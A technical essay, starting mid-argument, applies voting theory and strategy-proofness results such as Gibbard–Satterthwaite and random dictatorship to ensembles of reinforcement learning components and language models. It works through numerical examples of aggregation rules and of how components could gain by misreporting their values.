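Gibbard thought the theorem still mattered for rules that allow ties in voters' rankings. Any such rule that is strategy-proof must behave like a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes at every profile without ties. He considered these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, so a rule that behaves like one for a large class of profiles has the same defect. His corollary about lotteries that everyone would give up also holds for rules that allow ties.

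This argument is weaker for an ensemble if one component always has ties. For example, a component that only penalizes collisions may assign the same value to all safe actions. If it acts as the dictator, it rules out the unsafe actions and leaves the choice among the rest to the next component. Gibbard's objection concerns profiles without ties, which such an ensemble might never produce. But if the first component's estimates differ even slightly between safe actions, the ties disappear and the second component loses its influence.

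Drawing the order of the components at random makes the rule fairer. Under random serial dictatorship, each component in turn narrows the remaining options down to its favourites. Brandl and colleagues describe this rule as strategy-proof, but it can produce lotteries that are worse for everyone. In their example, four agents choose among a, b, c and d, with braces marking ties:

- Agent 1: {a, c}, then b, then d
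- Agent 2: {b, d}, then a, then c
- Agent 3: a, d, b, c
- Agent 4: b, c, a, d

The rule chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each, and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four agents would prefer an even chance of a and b under any utilities consistent with their preferences. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four agents and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties avoids this problem while remaining strategy-proof and treating all agents and all options alike. Their proof uses a weak form of strategy-proofness, which rules out only lies that benefit the agent under every set of utilities consistent with the agent's preferences.

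### Lotteries based on numerical reports

An aggregator that receives Q-values could in principle detect when a compromise is worth more to every policy than a random draw. According to *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025), deterministic strategy-proof rules must ignore the strength of preferences, but lotteries are less straightforward. Two results extend the 1977 theorem to numerical reports, under different assumptions.

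Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) allows reports of any kind, as long as there are finitely many options, voters and possible reports. Computers store numbers in a finite number of bits, so this covers any ensemble in practice. Gibbard assumes that every voter has a dominant report for every possible set of utilities. If we restrict the voters to a set of reports that includes these dominant ones, the rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. The result does not assume unanimity or any other kind of efficiency.

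Aanund Hylland's unpublished theorem of 1980 allows utilities to take any value in a continuous range, but it assumes unanimity. The version proved by Dutta and colleagues assumes at least three options and voters who maximize expected utility. Each voter reports utilities scaled from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and must have a single favourite, though other options may tie. Under these conditions, a rule is unanimous and strategy-proof if and only if it is a random dictatorship. A strategy-proof aggregator that always respects a unanimous first choice therefore can't use the reported utilities except to identify each voter's favourite.

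The result is harder to prove when voters report numbers instead of rankings, because changing one reported value could affect the probability of every option. Dutta and colleagues start with two voters whose favourites differ. Voter 1 likes x best, while voter 2 likes z best but x almost as much. Voter 2 could make x certain by naming it as its favourite, so reporting honestly must serve it nearly as well. As the gap between z and x shrinks, nearly all the probability must therefore fall on those two options. They then show that the split approaches the same proportions for every pair of options, with λ going to voter 1's favourite and 1 − λ to voter 2's.

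The proof must also show that a compromise always has probability zero. With three options, suppose voter 1 likes x best, voter 2 likes z best, and both like y almost as much as their favourite. Let pₓ, p_y and p_z be the probabilities of the three options in this case. Now suppose instead that voter 1 likes y best, x almost as much, and z not at all. If it votes honestly, it gets y with probability about λ and z otherwise. If it pretends to like x slightly more than y, it gets x or y with probability pₓ + p_y. Honesty must do at least as well, so λ ≥ pₓ + p_y. The same argument for voter 2 gives 1 − λ ≥ p_y + p_z. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1 + p_y, so p_y = 0. The proof extends to larger groups by merging two voters into one and using induction.

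The argument relies on voters who consider two options almost equally good. Dutta and colleagues show that if utilities can only differ by multiples of some minimum step, some rules other than random dictatorships are also unanimous and strategy-proof, although they approach random dictatorships as the step shrinks to zero.

The aggregator could also choose a shortlist and leave the final choice to a later stage. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that draw a shortlist at random. If voters can have different beliefs about which shortlisted option will win, every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is again a random dictatorship. If they treat all shortlisted options as equally likely, more rules are possible, such as drawing two voters and shortlisting both their favourites. But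 even these rules only shortlist options that some voter ranks first, so the second choice shared by the 1,000 voters would never reach the later stage.

### When a policy mixture is a random dictatorship

At a single decision, a policy mixture is a random dictatorship only if its weights do not depend on the components' reports and each component puts all its probability on its favourite action. Many ensembles fail at least one of these conditions.

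Components often have stochastic policies. A common one is softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly the probability is spread. At a temperature of 4, A's softmax policy gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. When the mixture draws this policy, A's expected value is 8.42. It would be 10 if A put all its probability on x. With equal weights, this change raises A's overall expected value by 0.53.

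Each component in a fixed-weight mixture therefore does best by putting all its probability on its favourite, whatever the others do. If all three components did so, the result would be the random dictatorship. A's expected value would fall from 5.69 under the softmax policies to 5.33, and C's from 5.63 to 4.67, while B's would rise from 5.63 to 5.67. The softmax policies were better for A and C because they left more probability on y.

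A component can act randomly without creating an incentive to misreport. Suppose each component picks a uniformly random action with a small fixed probability ε and its favourite otherwise, as in the ε-greedy exploration common in reinforcement learning. The random part does not depend on any report, so the mixture remains strategy-proof. It is not quite a random dictatorship, because an action that every component ranks first is no longer certain to be chosen.

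The weights can also give components an incentive to misreport their values. Suppose the aggregator weights each component by its apparent confidence, measured as the gap between its best and second-best reported values. The gaps for A, B and C are 4, 3 and 6, so honest reports give A a weight of 4/13 and an expected value of 5.85. If A reports 0 for y, its gap becomes 10, which raises its weight to 10/19 and its expected value to 7.16. Weights that vary with the state do not cause this problem if they do not depend on the reports. Repeated draws over an episode raise a separate question, because each component's later opportunities then depend on the others' choices.

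### Softmax over averaged values

An aggregator can instead average the components' Q-values and then apply softmax to the averages. In the running example at temperature 1, honest reports give x a probability of about 0.05, y 0.94 and z 0.01. If A reports 20 for x instead of 10, the average for x rises from 4.67 to 8, and the probabilities become 0.58, 0.42 and 0.01. A's expected value rises from 6.11 to 8.28.

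This rule rewards exaggeration more consistently than value averaging does. When the action with the highest average wins, a component gains nothing unless its report changes the winner. Under softmax, any increase in the reported value of a component's favourite raises that action's probability and leaves the other actions' probabilities in the same proportions to each other. So every component with a single favourite can gain at every profile, without knowing the others' reports, as long as it can still report a higher value for that favourite.

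Limiting reports to a range of 0 to 10 prevents A from reporting 20, but A can still report 0 for y instead of 6. That report raises the probability of x to 0.25 and A's expected value to 6.61, even though z, its worst action, also becomes more likely. With value averaging, the same limit stopped A from gaining in this example. A higher temperature weakens the effect of any given exaggeration, but it also weakens the effect of honest reports.

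Some lotteries can use numerical reports without rewarding exaggeration. *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers* (Barberà, Bogomolnaia and van der Stel, 1998) describes a large class of strategy-proof rules for voters who maximize expected utility. One such rule is a variant of the variance voting used by Ecoffet and Lehman. At a decision with m actions, it rescales each component's report to have mean 0 and variance 1, then averages the results. It gives each action a probability of 1/m plus c times the action's average, where c = 1/(m√(m − 1)) is the largest constant that never makes a probability negative.

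A component's report v affects its expected value only through the sum of U(a)v(a) over the actions, where U is its true utility. Every rescaled report has the same mean and variance, so this sum is largest when v is the honest report. In the running example, the rule gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.30, 0.47 and 0.22. The rule averages three lotteries, each depending on one component's report, so it is a mixture of unilateral rules, as Gibbard's 1978 result requires. It is not unanimous, so Hylland's theorem does not rule it out. With m actions, an action's probability cannot exceed 2/m, so with fifty actions even a unanimous favourite has at most a 4% chance.

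## Whether trained components have preferences

A component acting alone takes the available action with the highest Q-value. In the running example, A alone would take x, or y if x were unavailable. The theorems require no more of a preference than a ranking like this. But the order of a component's Q-values can mean something different once the component joins an ensemble.

### Components with different rewards

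The case for treating components as voters is clearest when an ensemble's members learn from different rewards. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a simulated bunny that must find food and avoid a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. One component, FindFood, gets a reward of 1 when the bunny eats and −0.1 at every other step. Another, AvoidWolf, gets −1 when the bunny meets the wolf and 0.1 at every other step. Splitting the task this way makes learning easier because each component tracks only the bunny and one other object, which gives 625 possible states, compared with 15,625 for a single learner that tracks all three.

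If the food lies just past the wolf, the two components rank the bunny's moves differently, even if each is exactly right about its own rewards. If FindFood misreported its values and the bunny then ate more often, FindFood would gain in the same sense as a voter who gets a better candidate elected by lying.

### Who takes the later actions

A Q-value includes rewards from later steps, so it depends on who chooses the later actions. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a design in which each component has its own reward function and learning process, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values. They found that the quality of the resulting policy depends on how the components learn. After component i takes action a in state s, gets reward rᵢ and reaches state s′, it moves its estimate Qᵢ(s, a) part of the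 way towards a target. Two common learning algorithms use different targets:

- Q-learning uses rᵢ + γ max over b of Qᵢ(s′, b), which assumes that the component's own favourite action comes next.
- Sarsa uses rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the whole system takes next.

In an ensemble, Q-learning's assumption is often false, and the component's value estimates then include rewards that it will never get. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, by Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, illustrates this with a small example. The system can stay where it is, go to goal 1 or go to goal 2, and reaching either goal ends the run. Component 1 is rewarded only for goal 1 and component 2 only for goal 2. The table gives the values of staying, goal 1 and goal 2, in that order, when both rewards are 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

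| Assumption about the next step | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component expects its own favourite (Q-learning) | 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 1 | 1.8, 1, 1 |
| The system will go to goal 1 | 0.9, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| The system will go to goal 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| The system will act at random from then on | 0.43, 1, 0 | 0.43, 0, 1 | 0.86, 1, 1 |

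With Q-learning, each component assigns staying a value of 0.9, calculated as if the system will move to that component's goal on the next step. The system cannot move to both goals at once, but the arbitrator adds the two values and chooses to stay. This repeats at every step, so the system never reaches either goal. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They prove that attractors cannot occur if no component ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn. Navigation tasks break this condition because a step away from a goal is worse than standing still.

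Sarsa avoids the problem because it learns on-policy values. Suppose the components share a discount factor, a learning rate α and a full view of the state. After each step, every component updates towards the action ā that the arbitrator currently rates highest in s′:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, ā)]

Adding these updates over all the components, and writing Q for the sum of their Q-values and r for the sum of their rewards, gives

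Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, ā)]

Since ā is the action with the highest summed value in s′, the last term is γ max over b of Q(s′, b). The update to the sum is then the ordinary Q-learning update for a single learner that receives the total reward, so the sum converges to the optimal values for that reward whenever the single learner would. The arbitrator does all the optimizing, and each component only evaluates the arbitrator's policy.

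Laroche and colleagues point out that this proof requires every component to observe the full state. If a component observes only part of it, as FindFood does, the arbitrator's behaviour may appear erratic in that component's observations, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. On a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, the two kinds of values led to similar scores, but only the local Q-learning values became very unstable when the experimenters added noise.

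### Preferences that depend on the aggregator

The table also shows a difficulty in applying the theorems. If the system will go to goal 2 on the next step, component 2 prefers staying to going to goal 1 now. If the system will go to goal 1 next, component 2 is indifferent between those options. Its reward function is the same in both cases, so only the aggregator's later behaviour changes its ranking.

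The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes how a voting rule responds to given preferences. If a component's preferences are its on-policy values, changing the rule can change them. We therefore cannot compare action voting with a random dictatorship on a single table of Q-values, except in a task that ends after one action. Similarly, if a component plans to exaggerate its reports at later steps, and this will change the later actions, its true values at the present step change too.

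We can still apply the theorem to one decision by fixing how the system will behave afterwards. Each action then has a definite value for each component, and we can ask whether a component could gain by misreporting at that decision alone. But the theorem guarantees only that some component can gain by misreporting in at least one profile, and that profile may not arise under a given aggregator.

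A designer can make the values independent of the aggregator, but only by making them less accurate. Q-learning does this by assuming that each component will choose all later actions. Laroche and colleagues also consider values that assume random later actions, as in the last row of the table. These are stable and create no attractors, but they lead to short-sighted plans. A component's preferences over complete courses of action, unlike those over single steps, follow from its reward function alone.

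### Incomparable reward scales

Russell and Zimdars's policy is optimal for the sum of the components' rewards, so it depends on the scale of each reward. Training does not determine that scale, since multiplying all of a component's rewards by 10 does not change how that component behaves on its own.

Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of mismatched reward scales. They scored the bunny separately from its components' rewards, giving it 1 for a step on which it ate, 0 for a step on which it met the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Summing the components' Sarsa values worked well when their scales were similar, but the system settled at a lower score when they multiplied AvoidWolf's reward by 10. They present this as a practical obstacle to reusing components, since two programmers working separately have no reason to choose matching scales.

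The obstacle has a theoretical counterpart. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, derived an impossibility result from Arrow's theorem. As Simpkins and Isbell describe it, no aggregator for three or more actions can meet all of these conditions:

- Universality: it works for any set of components.
- Unanimity: if every component prefers one action, the aggregator picks it.
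- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between two actions does not depend on a third.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one component's Q-values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no component always gets its way.

Nothing in this list involves misreporting. An aggregator can violate the independence condition even when every report is honest, although Simpkins and Isbell say that the condition stops a component from influencing the choice by lying about a third action. For example, variance voting, which rescales each component's values to the same variance, violates it. Suppose A's values for x, y and z are 10, 6 and 0, B's are 0, 7 and 10, and C's are 9, 10 and 0. Then y wins. If A's value for z were 8, x would win, even though no component's values for x or y changed. The smaller spread in A's values makes its preference for x over y count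 for more after rescaling.

Value averaging fails on scale invariance instead. Multiplying the components' Q-values would avoid that failure, since a tenfold change in one component's scale multiplies every product by 10. But this only works if all the values are positive. A component such as AvoidWolf can have negative values, and the product of two negatives is positive, so an action to which two components assign negative values could win. Adding a constant to all the values would make them positive without changing any component's ranking, but the choice of constant could change the winner.

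The result applies even to components that cannot lie, so guaranteeing honest reports does not avoid it. It requires that the components' values have no common scale. If an engineer sets the rewards so that one unit means the same for every component, scale invariance is no longer desirable, and summing the values satisfies the other four conditions.

Simpkins and Isbell's solution, Arbi-Q, adds an arbitrator that learns which component should act in each state. The arbitrator has its own reward, which for the bunny is the score described above. It learns to select AvoidWolf when the wolf is close and FindFood when the wolf is far away. Arbi-Q scored about as well as summing the components' values when their scales matched, and multiplying AvoidWolf's reward by 10 had no effect, because Arbi-Q uses only the selected component's highest-valued action. The designer still has to weigh food against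 safety, but only once, in the arbitrator's reward. If the trained arbitrator always selects the same component in a given state, that component is a dictator there, and the other components' reports have no effect on the decision.

### Components that share a reward

Many ensembles contain several copies of one learner, all trained on the same reward. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, describes EMAX, a recent design for tasks in which several agents must coordinate. Each agent has its own ensemble of value functions, which start from different random parameters and learn from separately drawn batches and different resampled versions of the agent's experience. After training, each value function votes for the action to which it assigns the highest value, and the agent carries out the action with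 the most votes.

The agents may have different goals, but the value functions inside one agent all estimate the same future reward. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Schäfer and colleagues justify the vote by arguing that one faulty estimate does no harm as long as most of the others favour the best action. Across 21 tasks with a common reward, EMAX improved on three standard algorithms by 60%, 47% and 538%. EMAX also uses the ensemble to guide exploration and stabilize learning, which contributed to these gains, but the researchers report that removing any of the three uses hurt performance.

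During training, EMAX computes its targets using the next action with the highest average value, but after training it picks actions by majority vote. Its values are therefore not quite on-policy for the vote. This could matter in states where the two rules choose different actions, but it does not give the value functions separate goals.

The running example shows why a shared reward matters. Suppose A, B and C are all estimating the same reward, and the true values of x, y and z are the averages of their estimates, 4.67, 7.67 and 3.33. Under action voting with ties going to x, B's false vote for y makes y win instead of x, and all three components gain 3. Under value averaging, A can exaggerate to make x win instead of y. A gains 4 by its own estimates, but every component, including A, actually loses 3.

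A's exaggeration fits the formal definition of manipulation if we treat its estimates as preferences. But A's estimates of its own reward are wrong, and the fact that B and C both rate y above x would be a reason to revise them. A person who likes x best has no such reason to change their taste because others prefer y.

In a common-interest vote, where all voters want the same thing but have different information, a change of vote that raises one voter's expected reward raises everyone's. Honest voting may still not be optimal. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vote on whether to accept restrictions during an epidemic. All voters want to accept if the risk is high and reject if it is low. Each gets a private signal that reads "high" with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low.

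With their numbers, three voters and even prior odds, a group whose members all vote according to their signals is right 97.2% of the time when the risk is high and 64.8% when it is low, or 81% overall. If one voter always rejects instead, the group is right 81% of the time when the risk is high and 84% when it is low, or 82.5% overall. That voter does better by ignoring its signal because its vote only matters when the other two signals disagree. They disagree with probability 0.18 if the risk is high and 0.48 if it is low, so a tie is strong enough evidence of low risk to outweigh one "high" signal.

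A designer would have no reason to prevent this kind of strategic voting, since it makes the group more accurate. Han and colleagues prove that when a group votes strategically between two options, the probability that it makes the decision an informed majority would make approaches one as the group grows. Their result assumes that no group of voters can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its votes together, and that the signals are independent given the true state. But an ensemble may have only five or ten members, and members trained on overlapping experience are likely to make some of the same errors.

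Components trained on different reward functions can still have the same goal. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* gives each component a different variant of one reward, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where Φ is a hint about how promising a state is. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the Φ of the starting state. The true Q-value of every action in s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the order of the actions doesn't change. The components learn at different speeds in different places, but they would rank actions the same way if training were perfect.

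### Components that output only probabilities

Some policies output only a probability distribution over actions, with no estimate of each action's value. The most probable action is a natural candidate for the component's favourite, but the order of the rest may mean little. If a component picks its favourite with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks uniformly at random, the other actions all have the same probability, even if some are far worse. In a policy trained only to maximize reward, the small probabilities of the other actions may reflect which actions were sampled by chance early in training.

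Knowing a component's favourite option is not enough to show that it can gain by manipulation. In the running example, B gains by voting for y instead of z only because it prefers y to x. If B simply outputs z with probability 1, we cannot infer from its output whether it prefers y to x. If every component were indifferent between all the options except its favourite, action voting would be strategy-proof for any number of options, because a component could gain only by making its favourite win, and voting for another option cannot help with that.

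*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats a component as a probability distribution P over outcomes and defines its utility for an outcome o as log P(o). This gives a full ranking by assuming that more probable outcomes have higher utility. The definition fits a softmax policy well. A's softmax policy at temperature 4 gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and multiplying the differences between their logarithms by 4 recovers the gaps between A's Q-values. The definition is harder to justify for a model trained to predict text. Such a model may give the word "fire" a high probability because the word is common in similar passages, without being disposed to bring about a fire.

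Lee and colleagues ask whether each component is better off in a group than alone. They compare a policy mixture, which they call a linear pool, with a logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one component gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Alone, each component has an expected utility of −0.554. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives probabilities of about 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, which raises each component's expected utility to −0.528. The linear pool gives 0.105, 0.79 and 0.105, which lowers it to −0.839.

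Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool cannot make some components better off without making others worse off. One proof uses entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Under log utility, if a component is no worse off in the group, then the group's distribution has at most as much entropy as the component's own, and less if the two distributions differ. But the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so this cannot hold for every component unless they are all identical. A logarithmic pool can benefit every component when there are at least three outcomes, as in the example, but not when there are two.

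They liken the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which one hostile component can do serious harm when the draw selects it. The comparison is loose unless each component puts nearly all its probability on its favourite. Their results also concern the benefits of joining the pool, not the incentive to report honestly. A logarithmic pool applies a softmax to averaged log probabilities, and a component can still gain by overstating its favourite's log probability.

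If a component's utility were log P, as in their definition, the component would do best by always choosing its most probable outcome. Instead, it chooses randomly according to P. Choosing this way is optimal only if the component maximizes expected log P plus the entropy of its choices, and such a component does not rank lotteries by expected utility.

### Components that do not maximize expected utility

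A component trained on ordinary rewards ranks lotteries by expected utility, as the 1977 theorem assumes. Two common changes to the training objective make this assumption false. Neither affects the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which involves no lotteries.

One is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, usually to make it explore more. With a bonus of weight τ, a lottery p is worth Σ p(a)Q(a) + τH(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) is its entropy. If A's values are 10, 6 and 0 and the weight is 4, getting x for certain is worth 10 to A, but the softmax lottery above is worth 8.42 + 3.07 = 11.49. Under expected utility, no lottery can be worth more than its best outcome.

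A component can then gain by lying even under a random dictatorship. Suppose the other two components both rank x first, and each component is equally likely to be drawn. If A reports honestly, x is certain, which is worth 10 to A. If A names y instead, the result is x with probability two-thirds and y with probability one-third. That lottery is worth 8.67 in reward and 2.55 in entropy, or 11.21 in total, so A gains by falsely naming its second choice.

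The example assumes that A values randomness in the ensemble's final choice. But training usually applies the bonus to a component's own policy, and many designers use it only for exploration and then run the policy without it. In such cases, the component's underlying reward may still be a better measure of what it gains from a lottery.

A risk-sensitive objective gives more weight to bad outcomes. One version values a lottery by the average of its worst half. By expected utility, C prefers an even lottery between y and z to x for certain. Under the worst-half objective, the lottery would be worth 0 and x would be worth 4, so C would prefer x.

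Random dictatorships remain strategy-proof for such a component, because an honest report moves probability from other options to the component's favourite, which cannot make the worst half worse. The other strategy-proof schemes in Gibbard's theorem also remain strategy-proof, because under them a false ranking can only move probability from better options to worse ones.

Rules that use numerical reports lose strategy-proofness more easily. The variance-voting lottery, which gives each action a probability that rises linearly with its average rescaled value, is strategy-proof for components that maximize expected utility. In the running example, it picks z, A's worst action, with probability 0.223. If A instead maximizes its average value over the worst half of outcomes, by probability, it does better by misreporting. An honest report gives it 3.32, while reporting x and y as equally good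 lowers the probability of z to 0.214 and raises that average to 3.43.

### Preferences in language models

A language model used as a component has no separate reward function to consult for its preferences, so researchers look for them in its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer and required an answer of "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed to reduce the effect of position, then fitted a utility with some random variation to each event.

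Larger models made more consistent choices. A model's preferences form a cycle when it prefers one event to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Cycles would rule out a ranking, but in the largest models they occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

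Mazeika and colleagues also tested directly whether models' preferences follow expected utility. They included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility a model's choices implied for each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of one party winning an election with any of several candidates. This is some evidence that large language models come close to satisfying the 1977 theorem's assumption about lotteries, at least in their stated preferences.

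Critics have questioned whether such answers reveal stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated this comparison for 11 countries with two answer scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

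They found similar effects in other tests. In one, five leading models answered survey questions from an international dataset, and they varied only the order of the answer options and whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human responses. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning first also changed some of their preferences substantially.

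These results weaken the case for inferring a fixed utility function from a model's answers, but they do not show that its choices are random. A model could be nearly indifferent between two options and still lean toward the same one whenever it has to choose. Khan and colleagues retested only one of the findings in *Utility Engineering*, on one model, and they accept that stable preferences may exist in narrower settings. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies.

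The answer format is part of an ensemble's aggregator. If each model must vote for an action, the forced choices are the relevant ones, and they may form a strict ranking. The same models may have no strict preference if they can abstain or report a tie. The 1977 theorem requires strict rankings, so whether it applies could depend on whether the prompt allows a neutral answer.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, which they think may be due to overlapping training data. An ensemble of strong language models may therefore have more of a common interest than one would expect of models from different developers. But the 500 events described states of the world, and models with similar preferences over those can still disagree about which of three actions to take in a particular task.

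## Counting the options: actions, trajectories and policies

For the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the number of possible outcomes matters, not the number of available actions. That number depends on whether an option is a single action, a trajectory (here, the sequence of actions over a run) or a whole policy. For example, an ensemble with two actions available at each step can follow 1,024 different trajectories in ten steps.

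### Two options at a single decision

Suppose three components choose between actions L and R by majority vote, and the ensemble's later behaviour is fixed. A component's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then it gets the action it prefers by voting honestly. Honesty is therefore never worse than lying, however the others vote. With three options, as in the running example, a component may do better by voting for its second choice.

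Other rules for two options are strategy-proof too. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) cites a theorem by Larsson and Svensson that, when voters have strict preferences, the strategy-proof rules that can select either option are exactly those called voting by committees. Such a rule lists the groups that can secure L by voting for it, and adding a member to a listed group always gives another listed group. For majority rule among three components, the list contains every group of two or three. If the list contains only the full group, any one component can force R. A designer could use a rule of this second kind to let any component stop a robot without giving any component a reason to misreport.

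Even with two options, some rules are not strategy-proof. Value averaging still rewards exaggeration, and some voting rules can also be manipulated. Under a parity rule, for example, L wins if an odd number of components vote for it. If exactly one other component votes for L, a component that prefers L has to vote for R to make L win. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, show that parity rules still pass a weaker test. A component that does not know the others' votes cannot tell when lying would help, because either vote could lead to either outcome.

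### Two decisions in a row

Choosing between two actions at each of T steps gives 2^T possible trajectories, which is four for two steps and over a million for twenty. Majority voting at each step can produce any of them, since the components could vote unanimously for any sequence. So even if each vote has only two options, the run as a whole has many more.

Suppose A, B and C vote on L or R at two successive steps. They rank the four trajectories as follows, where LR means L first and then R.

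| Component | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LR | RR | RL | LL |
| B | LL | LR | RL | RR |
| C | RR | RL | LL | LR |

If the components vote by on-policy value, we can find the result by working backwards.

- After L, the choice is between LL and LR. B and C prefer LL, so L wins.
- After R, the choice is between RL and RR. A and C prefer RR, so R wins.
- At the first step, L therefore leads to LL and R leads to RR. A and C prefer RR, so R wins.

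The result is RR, B's worst trajectory. No component could have gained by changing its vote at one step while the votes at the other step stayed the same.

Now suppose B's policy is fixed in advance to vote R after L. A also votes R there, so L leads to LR instead of LL. A prefers LR to RR, so it switches its first vote to L, which B also supports. The result is LR, B's second-best trajectory.

If the aggregator took complete rankings of the trajectories and worked out the votes from them, B could get the same result just by reporting LR above LL. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that some such manipulation exists, because this rule has four possible outcomes and no dictator.

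A voter who decides again at each step could not make this plan work. Once L had won the first vote, B could get LL, its favourite, by voting L with C. A could foresee this and would vote R at the first step to avoid LL, its worst trajectory, so the result would be RR again. But a frozen policy's parameters already determine its vote after L, even if a different vote would serve it better by then.

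B gains only because A changes its first vote, so A must still be learning after B's policy is fixed, or must be able to predict B's vote. If A and C had already frozen their original policies, R would still win the first step and B's commitment would have no effect. B must also stop learning. If it kept updating its on-policy values, it would learn from runs that reached L that voting L there leads to a better outcome, and it would abandon the commitment.

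### When the steps can be decided separately

Voting step by step can be strategy-proof if each component's preference at one step does not depend on the other steps. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (*Voting by Committees*, 1991) studied voters who choose a subset of K objects, such as which candidates to admit to a club. A series of choices between L and R has the same form if we treat each step as an object and include it in the subset when R wins.

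Preferences are separable if a voter's wish to include an object never depends on which other objects are included. Barberà and colleagues proved that, for voters with separable preferences, the strategy-proof rules that can select every subset are exactly those that hold a separate vote by committee on each object. If the rule must also treat all voters alike and respect unanimity, it has to use quotas, according to *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026). R then wins at a step if the number of components voting for it meets the quota, which can differ between steps. A designer could require a simple majority for most actions and unanimity for an irreversible one.

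In the two-step example, only B's preferences are separable, because it prefers L at each step whatever happens at the other. A always prefers R at the second step, but at the first step it prefers the opposite of the second action. C always prefers R at the first step, but it prefers the second action to match the first. B's commitment works because A's first vote depends on what will happen at the second step, which it would not if A's preferences were separable.

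*Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) gives a simpler case in which one of three voters wants at least one of two proposals, A and B, to pass. Supporting either proposal is consistent with that goal. But if one of the other voters rejects both and the other supports only A, the first voter succeeds by supporting A and fails by supporting only B. The voter therefore needs to know how the others will vote.

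In reinforcement learning, preferences are separable if an action never affects what later actions are worth. Rewards that add up over the steps don't guarantee this, because each reward depends on the current state, which earlier actions helped bring about. A system that picks an article for a different visitor at each step might come close to separability, but a robot moving through a building would not. Arribillaga and colleagues find that when preferences can take any form, a simple majority on each object gives the most protection of any quota rule against groups whose members can recognize a profitable joint lie without knowing how the others will vote.

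Voting on each step separately can also leave every component worse off, even when preferences are separable. Suppose three components choose between L and R at each of three steps. Each component loses 3 if R wins at one particular step, which is different for each component, and gains 1 for each of the other two steps that R wins. R wins every vote by two to one, so each component ends up with −1, whereas L at every step would have given each of them 0. With three or more steps, every non-dictatorial rule that votes on the steps separately can produce a trajectory that every component likes less than some other trajectory.

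Another drawback is that a component in the minority at every step loses every vote. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) considers repeated approval votes, where each voter can approve several options and the option with the most approvals wins the round. This procedure is strategy-proof but fails fairness conditions that apply across rounds. An aggregator could compensate by giving more weight to components that have lost earlier votes. But a component could then gain by voting against an action it likes when that action would win anyway, because the apparent loss would increase its later influence.

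### Drawing a component per episode or per step

A random dictatorship is strategy-proof at a single decision. Over a whole run, the incentives depend on how often the aggregator draws a component.

If the aggregator draws one component for the entire episode, the rule is a random dictatorship over policies. A component's policy matters only when the aggregator draws it, and the other components then have no influence, so its favourite policy is best whatever the others do. Q-learning's assumption that a component will choose all later actions is also correct in this case.

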